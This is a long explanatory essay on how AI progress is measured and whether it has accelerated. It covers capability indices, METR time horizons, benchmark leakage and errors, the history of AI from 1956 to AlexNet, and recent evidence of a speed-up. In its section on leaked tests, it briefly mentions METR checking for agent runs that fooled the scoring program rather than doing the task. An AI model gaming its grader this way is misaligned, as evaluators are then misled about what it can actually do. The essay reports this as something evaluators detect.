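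### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index needs no human timings. It uses the method behind the capability scores of Ho and colleagues, who assumed that each benchmark result depends on the gap between the model's ability and the test's difficulty:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. Each benchmark has its own estimate of α, which deals with the problem that made odds on different tests impossible to compare.

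A small example with α equal to 1 shows how this links models that never took the same test. Model A scores 50% on an easy test. Model B scores 90% on the easy test and 20% on a hard one. Model C takes only the hard test and scores 70%.

1. Set the easy test's difficulty at 0. A score of 50% means that ability equals difficulty, so A's ability is 0.
2. B's score of 90% corresponds to odds of 9, and the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.2. B's ability is therefore 2.2.
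3. B's 20% on the hard test means that this test is 1.4 units above B's ability, at 3.6.
4. C's 70% puts it 0.8 above the hard test, at 4.4.

A computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, yet the estimated ability of the best models rises roughly in a straight line over time.

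The units are arbitrary, as with temperature, so Epoch AI fixes the scale at two points. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of which models academic papers test, gives these points as 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 125.8 in March 2023, o1 at 142.3 in December 2024 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. That is a rise of about 41 points from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra in three and a half years, or just under 12 a year.

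Each equal step on the index multiplies the odds by the same amount, so a straight line there resembles a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart. The index's steady rise is therefore consistent with explosive growth in the time horizon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success. By that rule, 41 points are about eight doublings, or roughly 300-fold, though this extends the rule beyond the models that METR had measured.

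The index covers more kinds of work than the time horizon does, including mathematics, factual knowledge and writing, but its units are harder to interpret. Most people have a better idea of what a five-hour task is like than of what 167 points means. Faults in the benchmarks that make up the index also affect its results.

### Leaked questions and faulty tests

Developers train models on internet text that often includes benchmark questions and their answers, so a model can score well from memory. To measure this effect for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote over a thousand new problems to match a popular benchmark of school arithmetic. Some models scored up to about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the frontier models scored almost the same on both.

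For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs by following ImageNet's original procedure. Networks were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs than on the old ones. But the networks that did better on the old photographs also did better on the new ones, by a slightly larger margin. This suggests that the old scores were too high but the improvement between networks was real, which may not be true of every test.

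SWE-bench Verified is a worse case. It contains 500 real faults from open-source programs, and a model passes if its repair satisfies automatic checks. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes OpenAI's February 2026 audit of the benchmark. The audit found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. It also found that of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% had checks that rejected correct repairs. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI also rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

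These two faults make each other worse. If a check accepts only one way of writing a repair, it passes a model that has memorized the original but fails a skilled model that writes the repair differently, so high scores partly measure memory.

The audit also weakens a check on METR's results. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified and found that horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. They suspected that the benchmark's time estimates were too short for easy problems, but leaked solutions could also help explain the faster doubling. Either way, the 70-day figure deserves little weight.

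Test questions written by experts also contain mistakes. In 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit research laboratory, checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the official answers. Epoch AI released *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

The FrontierMath corrections mean that Tier 4's first and latest scores come from different versions, but this explains little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a launch score of 5% would be only about 9% of the rest, far below 98%. Another concern is that OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath and could see most of its problems and solutions, as Epoch AI disclosed in January 2025. Epoch AI kept some problems back to check whether this access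 affected scores.

METR keeps many of its tasks private and lets outside companies run a model on them only if those companies store no data. Its staff also look for runs in which an agent fooled the scoring program instead of doing the task. These precautions reduce the risk of leaks but don't stop developers from training on similar work. *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express describes OpenAI and Anthropic as fighting to outdo each other's time horizons, which gives them a motive for such training.

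### Half the time or four times in five?

Critics often object that a 50% success rate is far too low for real work. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that reliability is the main weakness of current AI and that METR's headline figure doesn't address it.

METR also reports horizons at 80% success, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. The gap is about tenfold for Claude Opus 4.6, which Metavert lists at 12 hours for 50% success and 70 minutes for 80%. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a shorter 50% horizon, at 6.4 hours, but a longer 80% horizon, at 90 minutes. The choice of threshold can therefore change which model appears to be ahead, although the margins of error here are wide.

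The choice of success rate has much less effect on the measured speed. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost the same as the 207 days at 50%. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter and both double every seven months, it reaches any given length about 16 months later.

Nobody knows whether this holds at 99%. To measure it, METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones would distort the result. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposes a simple model in which an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, so its chance of success halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about 1/69 of it. An agent with a 5.7-hour horizon at 50% would have a 5-minute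 horizon at 99%. The measured 80% horizon is less than a third of the 50% horizon, so the real 99% horizon may be shorter than the model predicts.

However, an agent can still be reliable on some tasks near its 50% horizon. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks belong to which group can get more reliable work than the average suggests. People also failed often, succeeding in only 286 of the 558 timed attempts at METR's longer tasks.

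### Tidy tasks and messy jobs

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. The instructions are complete, a program scores the result, no other people are involved and a mistake rarely does lasting harm. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers, because the tasks are so unrealistic and the people who set the times were so few and unrepresentative.

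Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection. They scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether a task was novel or its surroundings changed while the agent worked. Agents did worse on messier tasks, but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. This is useful evidence about the trend, but it can't settle the objection, because every task was still scored automatically, unlike the messiest jobs.

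The human times also depend on who does the work. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A "two-hour task" on METR's chart is therefore closer to a task that takes a new employee two hours, and an experienced one could finish it in ten or twenty minutes.

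Naam compares the chart with work inside AI companies. From data the companies published in 2026, he concludes that agents succeeded 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for vague instructions and broken tools. The horizons he infers from models' scores on Epoch AI's index are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

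The difference between contractors and experts could account for much of this gap. If that difference is about tenfold, a gap of three or four times remains, and messier work is a plausible reason for it. The comparison also has problems, because employees choose which jobs to give an agent. As agents improve, employees may give them harder and vaguer jobs, which would hold the success rate down. Still, the data are a strong reason not to assume that an agent with a 12-hour horizon can do 12 hours of an expert's work.

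METR has since added tasks that require judgement, as part of the work presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

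### Running out of long tasks

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes to locate the model's 50% point. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people 8 hours or less. Once a model completes nearly all of them, its horizon could be any length above that of the longest task.

The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from about 5 to 61 hours, so its apparent lead over earlier models could be mostly noise. Estimates for recent models are also more sensitive to small choices in the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to a statistical setting that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

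METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was 17.4 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR marks estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with that suite. When METR last added to the chart, in May 2026, GPT-5.4 was the newest model with an estimate below this limit.

Marcus points out that the same tasks leave plenty of room if one demands 80% success. The 80% horizon of Mythos Preview is about 3 hours, well within the range that the suite covers. But demanding 80% success only postpones the problem, because if that horizon doubles every seven months, it will pass 16 hours in less than a year and a half.

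METR's November 2026 update adds much longer tasks, which take many more hours to time people on. The original study needed 2,529 hours of human work. Timing four people on each of fifty 40-hour tasks would take 8,000 hours, over three times as many.

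## Was progress slower before 2006?

METR's chart of time horizons starts with GPT-2 in 2019, and Epoch AI's index covers only models with scores on recent benchmarks, so neither measures how fast AI progressed before 2006. The older evidence consists of demonstrations and a few records kept on one scale for decades. In those records, the pace of progress in chess programs showed no lasting change after 2006, while progress in image recognition sped up sharply, though not until 2012.

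### From the Logic Theorist to SHRDLU

In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Clifford Shaw ran the Logic Theorist, often described as the first AI program, on a computer at the RAND Corporation. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a classic work of formal logic. The program started from the theorem and worked backwards, searching for an axiom or an earlier theorem from which it would follow. It used rules of thumb to choose which steps to skip.

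Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that improved with practice. It scored each position using a weighted sum of features such as the number of pieces. It then looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions there, and adjusted the weights to bring its first score closer to the later one. In 1962 the program won a game against a strong amateur, Robert Nealey. He beat it in a rematch the following year. In 1966 it lost all eight of its games against two contenders for the world title, which no program held until 1994.

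The most admired program of the period was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his 1971 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A user typed English sentences about a simulated table of coloured blocks, and SHRDLU moved the blocks with an imaginary arm and answered questions about them. It could work out what "it" referred to and point out when a question was ambiguous. There was so little to talk about that Winograd could write separate code for each verb. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how researchers expected SHRDLU's techniques to lead to programs that understood English in general, but the techniques did not. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the program's famous dialogue and that it was never reliable even with blocks.

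In fifteen years researchers had gone from programs that proved textbook theorems to programs that appeared to hold a conversation. These programs were hard to extend because most of them searched through possible sequences of steps. If there are ten options at each step, a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further in the same time. In the 1970s researchers applied the new mathematics of computational difficulty to planning, learning and game playing, and found that most of the key problems had the same limitation.

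### The ALPAC and Lighthill reports

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and faith in it collapse. Early AI was vulnerable because a few government agencies paid for most of the research, which had produced almost nothing companies wanted to buy.

Machine translation was the first area of AI to lose its funding. American money for it dried up after ALPAC, a committee sponsored by the American defence department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, concluded in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators.

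Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to review the field. He described his review, *Artificial Intelligence*, as a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion. He supported practical work on automation and the use of computers to study the brain, but opposed funding the work that was supposed to join the two in a general science of machine intelligence. The council published his review with replies from four other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

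Accounts of the purpose of Lighthill's review differ. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, who had no reason to be kind to Lighthill, writes in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the council wanted help deciding on funding requests. But *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, says the council commissioned the review to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's in Edinburgh.

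The same article questions whether a general winter followed. The AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, although AI is usually said to have shrunk from 1974 to 1980. Membership doubled every three years and four months, about the rate at which submissions to the NeurIPS conference have grown since 2012. The American defence research agency did become stricter about what it funded after 1973, and a few famous laboratories suffered. Their members later wrote most of the memoirs, which may explain the decade's bad reputation. However, membership measures interest rather than results, and AI could have gained members while its programs hardly improved.

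### Expert systems and the slump of the late 1980s

Starting in the 1970s, many researchers concluded that programs needed more knowledge, and that better reasoning alone would not help much. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as rules of the form "if these things are true, conclude this". To build one, an engineer interviewed a specialist, wrote down candidate rules and ran them on test cases. When the system made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules that had led to it and asked the specialist what to change.

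XCON was the best-known success. It turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation computers into lists of compatible parts. Its first version had 480 rules. The company claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

People at the time thought the field was advancing quickly. Governments in Japan, Britain, continental Europe and the United States set up large programmes. Peter Hart, who co-founded an expert-system company in 1983, recalled that a new one seemed to appear every week. At the main American AI conference in 1984, anyone with a few months' experience could get a well-paid job. Drew McDermott of Yale University warned at the same conference of a coming "AI winter", in which every start-up would fail and researchers would rename their projects to avoid the words "artificial intelligence".

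Most of this happened within five years. Expert systems did not learn, so people had to write and maintain every rule. By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, and few other customers could afford anything similar. The American defence research agency gave up its flagship driverless vehicle at the end of 1987. By 2010 English-language books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak.

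Counting mentions of artificial intelligence exaggerates the slump, because much of the research continued under other names, such as machine learning and pattern recognition. The defence programme that abandoned the vehicle also did good work on speech recognition.

### Statistics and Deep Blue

Researchers working under those other names mostly replaced hand-written rules with data. A 1990s speech recogniser used recordings to estimate how likely each sound was to produce a given stretch of audio, and text to estimate how likely each word was to follow the one before it. It then searched for the most probable sentence.

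This sometimes brought very fast gains, as in parsing, where a program works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) lists reported accuracies of 60 to 77% in 1989, 90% in 1992 and 93.2% in 2008. Taken at face value, errors fell by more than half in three years, then by only about a third over the next sixteen. The tests differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a field could improve quickly well before 2006 and slowly around that year.

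The best-known result of the period relied little on machine learning. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, used hundreds of specially designed chips to examine about 200 million positions a second.

### Chess and Go

Chess has the best long record, because programs play one another and receive Elo ratings. If one player is rated d points above another, then

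expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 50 points gives an expected score of 57%, and a lead of 500 points gives 95%. Each additional 120 points doubles the odds, so a steady rise in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

Grace found that the best programs gained about 50 points a year over four decades, so those odds doubled every 2.4 years. The rise was fairly smooth from 1985 to 2007, but nearly all the progress between 2006 and 2013 came in one jump in 2008, when the program Rybka 3 appeared. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the trend as a straight line from 1984 to 2018 and finds that the jump equaled about four years of ordinary progress. The Swedish association that keeps the ratings had also moved to faster computers that year, so better software explains only part of the jump. Nothing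 in the record suggests that chess programs improved faster after 2006 than before.

Grace credits about half of the gain in chess to hardware and the rest to methods, though she calls the estimates very noisy. We can see how noisy they are by assuming that computers double in speed every two years.

- An estimate from the 1970s and 1980s gives 200 points for a sixfold increase in speed. That works out at 39 of the 50 points a year.
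- Chess programmers' rule of thumb is 60 points for each doubling of speed, or 30 points a year.
- The 2008 change of computers suggests 0 to 30 points for each doubling, or at most 15 a year.

The first estimate comes from weaker programs, which gain more from looking one move further ahead. If it applied to the best programs of the 1980s, their software would have hardly improved in that decade, which Grace finds implausible.

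Go programs gained about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is an extra piece that the weaker player puts on the board before the game as a handicap. Progress was uneven. Computers competing for the Ing prize, which required them to beat strong teenage players, once cut their handicap from 17 stones to 13 in a year, and at another time made no progress for three years. Grace again attributes roughly half of the gain to hardware. Doubling a Go program's computing power gave it about a 65% chance of beating its former self, with smaller gains at higher levels.

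By 2013 the best Go programs were strong amateurs. If they had kept improving by one stone a year, they would probably have needed several more years to reach the level of the top professionals, so AlphaGo was ahead of the trend when it beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. But AlphaGo ran on more than a thousand processors and learned from millions of positions, while individuals, pairs and university teams had written most of the earlier programs. This makes it hard to tell how much of AlphaGo's lead came from deep learning and how much from a bigger budget.

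### Logic solvers and planning software

A SAT solver looks for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a long logical formula. Engineers use them to check chip designs, among other things. In competitions from 2007 to 2011, run on nearly the same hardware, the best solving time for industrial and handcrafted problems fell by 19% a year. At that rate, solvers doubled in speed about every three years through better methods alone. Grace's summary gives a lower range, 5 to 15% a year, which doesn't match her table.

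Earlier records show much faster gains. One formula took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and a hundredth of a second in 2001. However, a researcher picked this formula and others afterwards to show how far the solvers had come, and part of the gain may have come from faster computers. Another formula on his list remained unsolved in every year.

Planning software may have improved even faster. Mixed integer programming finds the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft on a route. Grace reports that some of these programs roughly doubled in speed every year, apart from hardware gains. Most of her evidence covers 1988 to 2007. That rate is about as fast as the 1.7-fold to 2.7-fold annual efficiency gains measured for deep learning over long periods. In a related type of problem, better methods brought a 3,300-fold gain in the years up to 2004, compared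 with 1,600-fold from hardware. Better methods then brought very little gain until 2011.

It is debatable whether this counts as AI, and people noticed these cases partly because the gains were large. Still, they show that methods could improve twofold a year long before deep learning.

In all six areas she examined, Grace found that better methods contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware, or between a third and a half of the total gain. She could not separate the two for factoring large numbers. The record there grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but researchers also used about ten thousand times as much computing on each attempt in 2010 as in 1990.

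### Speech and images

Telephone conversations are hard for speech recognisers to transcribe, and IBM has tested its systems on them since the 1990s. The last column below assumes that mistakes fall on words at random.

| Year | Words wrong | Chance of getting a ten-word sentence fully right |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 43% | 0.4% |
| 2004 | 15.2% | 19% |
| 2015 | 8% | 43% |
| 2017 | 5.5% | 57% |

From 1995 to 2004 the error rate in speech recognition halved every six years. It then took almost twelve years to halve again, even though deep networks arrived around 2011. After 2015 it fell at a rate of one halving every four years. Deep learning ended the slow period, but progress afterward was not much faster than in the late 1990s. The test recordings varied over the years, so small differences between these rates mean little.

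Image recognition shows the clearest break. The best error rate in the ImageNet contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet cut it to 16.4%, or to 15.3% with additional training images. The drop to 16.4% was about four years' progress at the previous year's rate, so AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet three years ahead of the trend. It was four years ahead measured by the logarithm of the error rate, and six years ahead measured by the reciprocal.

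All three figures depend on results from only two contests, which are too few to establish a trend. The years after AlexNet are better evidence. The error rate fell to 2.3% by 2017, halving every 21 months. At the pace of 2010 to 2011, one halving would have taken nearly eight years. Scores in PASCAL VOC, an older contest for finding objects in photographs, improved little in 2011, which supports the idea that the field had been slowing down.

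Progress on the MNIST digits slowed after 2003, but by then the best programs made so few mistakes that the slowdown is weak evidence about the methods.

In language, by contrast, programs improved steadily at word analogies and at recognising paraphrases into the mid-2010s, and the best of them used no deep learning. Scores on language tests such as GLUE surged only in 2018, after the Transformer was introduced. Progress therefore sped up at different times in speech, images and language, and it did not speed up in any of them in 2006.

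### Papers, patents and a long-run index

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, tried to measure progress across the whole field over five decades. They collected yearly counts of AI papers and patents, chess ratings, and scores on two well-known benchmarks. They also built an index from 8,858 tests, each pairing a task with a dataset. The index is based on the percentage improvement of each new record, with more weight on tests that many researchers have tried. It also rises faster when there are many new records relative to the number of tests added in the past year.

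They then explained output, Y, with a standard formula from economics:

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

K is the computing power available in the United States, calculated from spending on computers, the price of computing and how fast machines wear out. L is the number of American computer scientists and systems analysts, and A is a constant that also absorbs the units. The exponent on L is about 0.8, because about 80% of the value produced in American research companies goes to staff, and under the usual economic assumptions that share equals the exponent. The exponents aren't fitted to the data on AI.

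The formula implies that doubling computing power raises output by 15%, while doubling the number of researchers raises it by 74%. Computing has still mattered a lot because it has grown so much. Computing power must double five times to double output, so if Moore's law doubles computing power every two years, output doubles every ten, which is what Douglas and Verstyuk found for papers and patents. They conclude that Moore's law was the main driver of progress, but that people underrate the contribution of researchers. The five-to-one ratio holds only if the number of researchers stays the same. If that number also doubled every ten years, output would double about every five and a half years.

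They describe the growth as roughly constant over long periods and say that the AI winters don't stand out. But their comparison uses only one year per decade before 2000, so a slump from 1974 to 1980 could fall entirely between two data points.

The results also show signs of a faster pace. Benchmark scores and the index doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, and patents have grown equally fast since 2012. Only papers, patents and chess have useful data from before 2006, since the index has very few tests before 2009. Chess programs had been improving at a similar rate for decades, so the benchmarks alone don't prove that the pace changed. The acceleration in patents is better evidence, although companies may file patents because a subject is fashionable.

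Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that AI's share of all computing has grown. Sales by Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. If computing for AI doubled every six months after 2010, output would double every 2.5 years by their formula, which is close to what they found. On that view, AI sped up because companies put far more computing into it, while each unit of computing contributed no more to progress than before.

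### A higher rate or a useful threshold?

These records support two explanations of why AI seems to have taken off. Deep learning may have raised the rate of progress, or AI may have been improving exponentially all along, and its products only became good enough to use in the 2010s.

The speech figures show how the second could happen. A recogniser that gets one ten-word sentence in 250 right is useless for dictation, but one that gets more than half right can save time. Users would notice a sudden change even if the error rate had halved at regular intervals. Chess is a more complete example. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* dates the first complete chess program to about 1957, forty years before Deep Blue's win. By the 1990s programs were better than nearly every human player, but Deep Blue's match against the world champion got most of the attention.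 AlexNet also crossed a threshold, as the first ImageNet entry to do better than a human beginner, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*.

| Series | Before | After | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | doubled every 21 months | every 6 months from 2010 | higher rate |
| ImageNet errors | would halve in 8 years (2010–2011) | halved every 21 months from 2012 | higher rate |
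| AI patents | doubled every 10 years over the long run | every 2.5 to 3 years from 2012 | higher rate |
| Telephone speech errors | halved every 6 years to 2004 | every 12 years, then every 4 | unclear |
| Chess ratings | 50 points a year | one jump in 2008, no lasting change | steady growth |
| AI papers | doubled every 10 years | about the same | steady growth |

The steady series are weaker evidence than they look, because the chess programs, Go programs and logic solvers in Grace's December 2013 study did not use deep networks. Her data show that older kinds of AI improved steadily, but not whether deep learning improved faster. For the tasks that deep learning took over early, the records mostly suggest faster progress starting between 2010 and 2012. The public probably noticed when it did because AI systems crossed performance thresholds.

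### Why the early tasks make a poor comparison

Each of the long series measures one narrow skill. Deep Blue's rating measures how well it played chess, and forty years of gaining 50 points a year brought chess programs no closer to translating a letter. A single model can now translate letters, write programs and prove theorems. The series don't measure this breadth, so they probably understate the difference between the two periods. Giving old programs modern tests wouldn't solve the problem, because Samuel's checkers program and the parsers of 2005 would all score zero on Humanity's Last Exam, and the scores would show no progress between them.

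Tasks with long records are also unusual in that they are easy to score and people kept working on them for decades. Nobody kept a yearly record of how well programs could discuss a table of blocks, so SHRDLU and the attempts to extend it don't appear in any of these series.

How fast progress appears also depends on the scale, as Grace points out. If a chess program's speed doubles every two years, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially, while its rating rises in a straight line. She adds that an extra percentage point of accuracy probably improves a translation program's usefulness more at 90% than at 30%, so usefulness can keep growing even as gains in accuracy slow.

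The impressions of people at the time can't settle the question either. Those at the 1984 conference thought the field was moving very fast shortly before it collapsed. In May 2012, about five months before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote that in most vision and language tasks the best software tends to level off far below human ability and then improve extremely slowly.

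## Has the pace changed since 2006?

AI progress has sped up at least once since 2006. Training compute began growing faster around 2010, and errors in image recognition began falling faster in 2012. It is harder to tell whether the pace changed again after 2024, because the evidence covers only a few years.

### One line or two

To test for a change of pace, researchers plot a measure of progress against time and compare two descriptions of it. One is a straight line:

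score = a + b × t

The other bends at a break date T:

score = a + b × t + c × (t − T), where the last term counts only after T

Here b is the pace before the break and b + c is the pace after it. The bent line always fits at least as well as the straight one, since it becomes the straight line when c is zero. Researchers therefore test whether the improvement in fit is larger than chance would explain.

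A change in pace can be hard to establish. Suppose an index rises by 8 points a year for eighteen months and then by 16 points a year for the next eighteen.

| Month | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 100 | 104 | 108 | 112 | 120 | 128 | 136 |
| Best single line | 97.4 | 103.4 | 109.4 | 115.4 | 121.4 | 127.4 | 133.4 |

The pace appears to have doubled, but a single straight line rising by 12 points a year fits all seven models' scores to within 3.4 points. If each score is uncertain by two or three points, seven models are too few to tell whether the pace really changed.

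Researchers who test thirty possible dates for a change in pace and keep the one that fits best will often find a convincing change even when the pace was steady. They also have to rule out a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, which looks much like a steeper slope when only a few models have come out since.

The industry's best score can start rising faster even when no company has sped up. If one company's models gain 8 points a year and a rival's start lower but gain 15, the best score rises by 8 a year until the rival overtakes, and by 15 afterwards. Something like this happened with revenue. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he covers. OpenAI had been growing three-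 to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased.

Whether the pace has changed also depends on the scale used to measure ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. If models' ability grew steadily, they would pass through that range quickly, and METR's chart of time horizons would show progress speeding up and then slowing down. The same models would lie on a straight line on a chart of difficulty. Statistics alone can't be used to determine which scale is right.

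### Counting papers, and the "wall" of 2024

Tang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, measured speed by the time between events, such as the posting of one paper and the next. They used 117,509 AI papers posted between 1993 and 2019 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before journals publish them. By 2019 researchers were posting 3.8 AI papers an hour, 148 times the rate of 1994. A deep learning paper appeared every 52 minutes, over 1,000 times as often as in 1994, and about five people an hour posted their first AI paper. The average wait for a paper's first citation was about 0.2 years from 2014 to 2019, a fifth of what it had been from 2000 to 2007.

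A 148-fold rise over 25 years is a doubling only every three and a half years, about the same rate as for submissions to the NeurIPS conference. Part of the rise comes from the website's growing popularity.

The shorter wait for citations is also weak evidence. If ten times as many people are writing papers, someone will usually cite a given paper sooner, even if research moves no faster. Tang and colleagues also collected the papers in February 2020, so any paper from late 2019 that had already been cited must have been cited very quickly. Their results show that the field became much busier, but not that each year brought larger improvements.

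By late 2024 many people were worried about a slowdown instead. That November, news outlets reported that the largest new models were improving less than their developers had hoped. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's makers and a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that results from scaling up pre-training had levelled off.

He had a point about pre-training, since OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. But test scores kept rising. Bengio and colleagues report that between December 2024 and the autumn of 2025 the best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, rose from about 75% to 85%. On FrontierMath it rose from about 10% to 25% during 2025. The odds of a right answer nearly doubled on the first test and tripled on the second. Bengio and colleagues say these gains came largely without larger training runs.

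### The bend of 2024

AI progress had already sped up by the time people were talking about it stalling, according to Epoch AI's data. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI used data to December 2025 and found that the best score on its Capabilities Index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The new pace was about 15 points a year, so the old one was about 8. With data to September 2026, Epoch AI gives 14 points a year since September 2024, which suggests that the pace changed once and has been fairly steady since.

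METR's time horizons also grew faster in recent years. The doubling times below come from its update of January 2026.

| Models included | Doubling time | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 3.6 |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 6.9 |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17 |

The last row probably exaggerates the change because it starts in 2024, after a year with almost no growth. On METR's current tasks, GPT-4 from March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus from March 2024 both have a horizon of about 4 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4.9 hours in November 2025. The horizon doubled about every 160 days measured from GPT-4, and about every 100 days measured from Claude 3 Opus. Either way, it grew faster than the long-run rate.

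METR's correction of March 2026 matters much less. It cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which is about a third of one doubling. At the fastest rate, horizons double roughly eight times in two years, so losing a third of a doubling lengthens the doubling time from 89 days to about 93.

The most likely cause of the change is reasoning models such as o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. But developers can't keep increasing the compute they use to train these models with reinforcement learning as fast as they did at first. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, estimates that the horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of compute spending.

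Epoch AI's index showed no such slowdown by September 2026. The best score rose by 17 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 points a year. That is slightly above the trend since 2024, but too little to count as a second acceleration.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The main evidence for a second bend comes from inside one company, Anthropic. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. The data included training compute, staff numbers, use of AI and benchmark scores for unreleased models.

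METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. Most of the team agreed, but not all. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the team had not expected to find much acceleration.

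The most important published estimate comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval accounts for uncertainty from errors in each model's score but not from the choice of models. The interval also depends on one assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, which affects how far apart two scores lie on the index. Under other assumptions, the speed-up ranges from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

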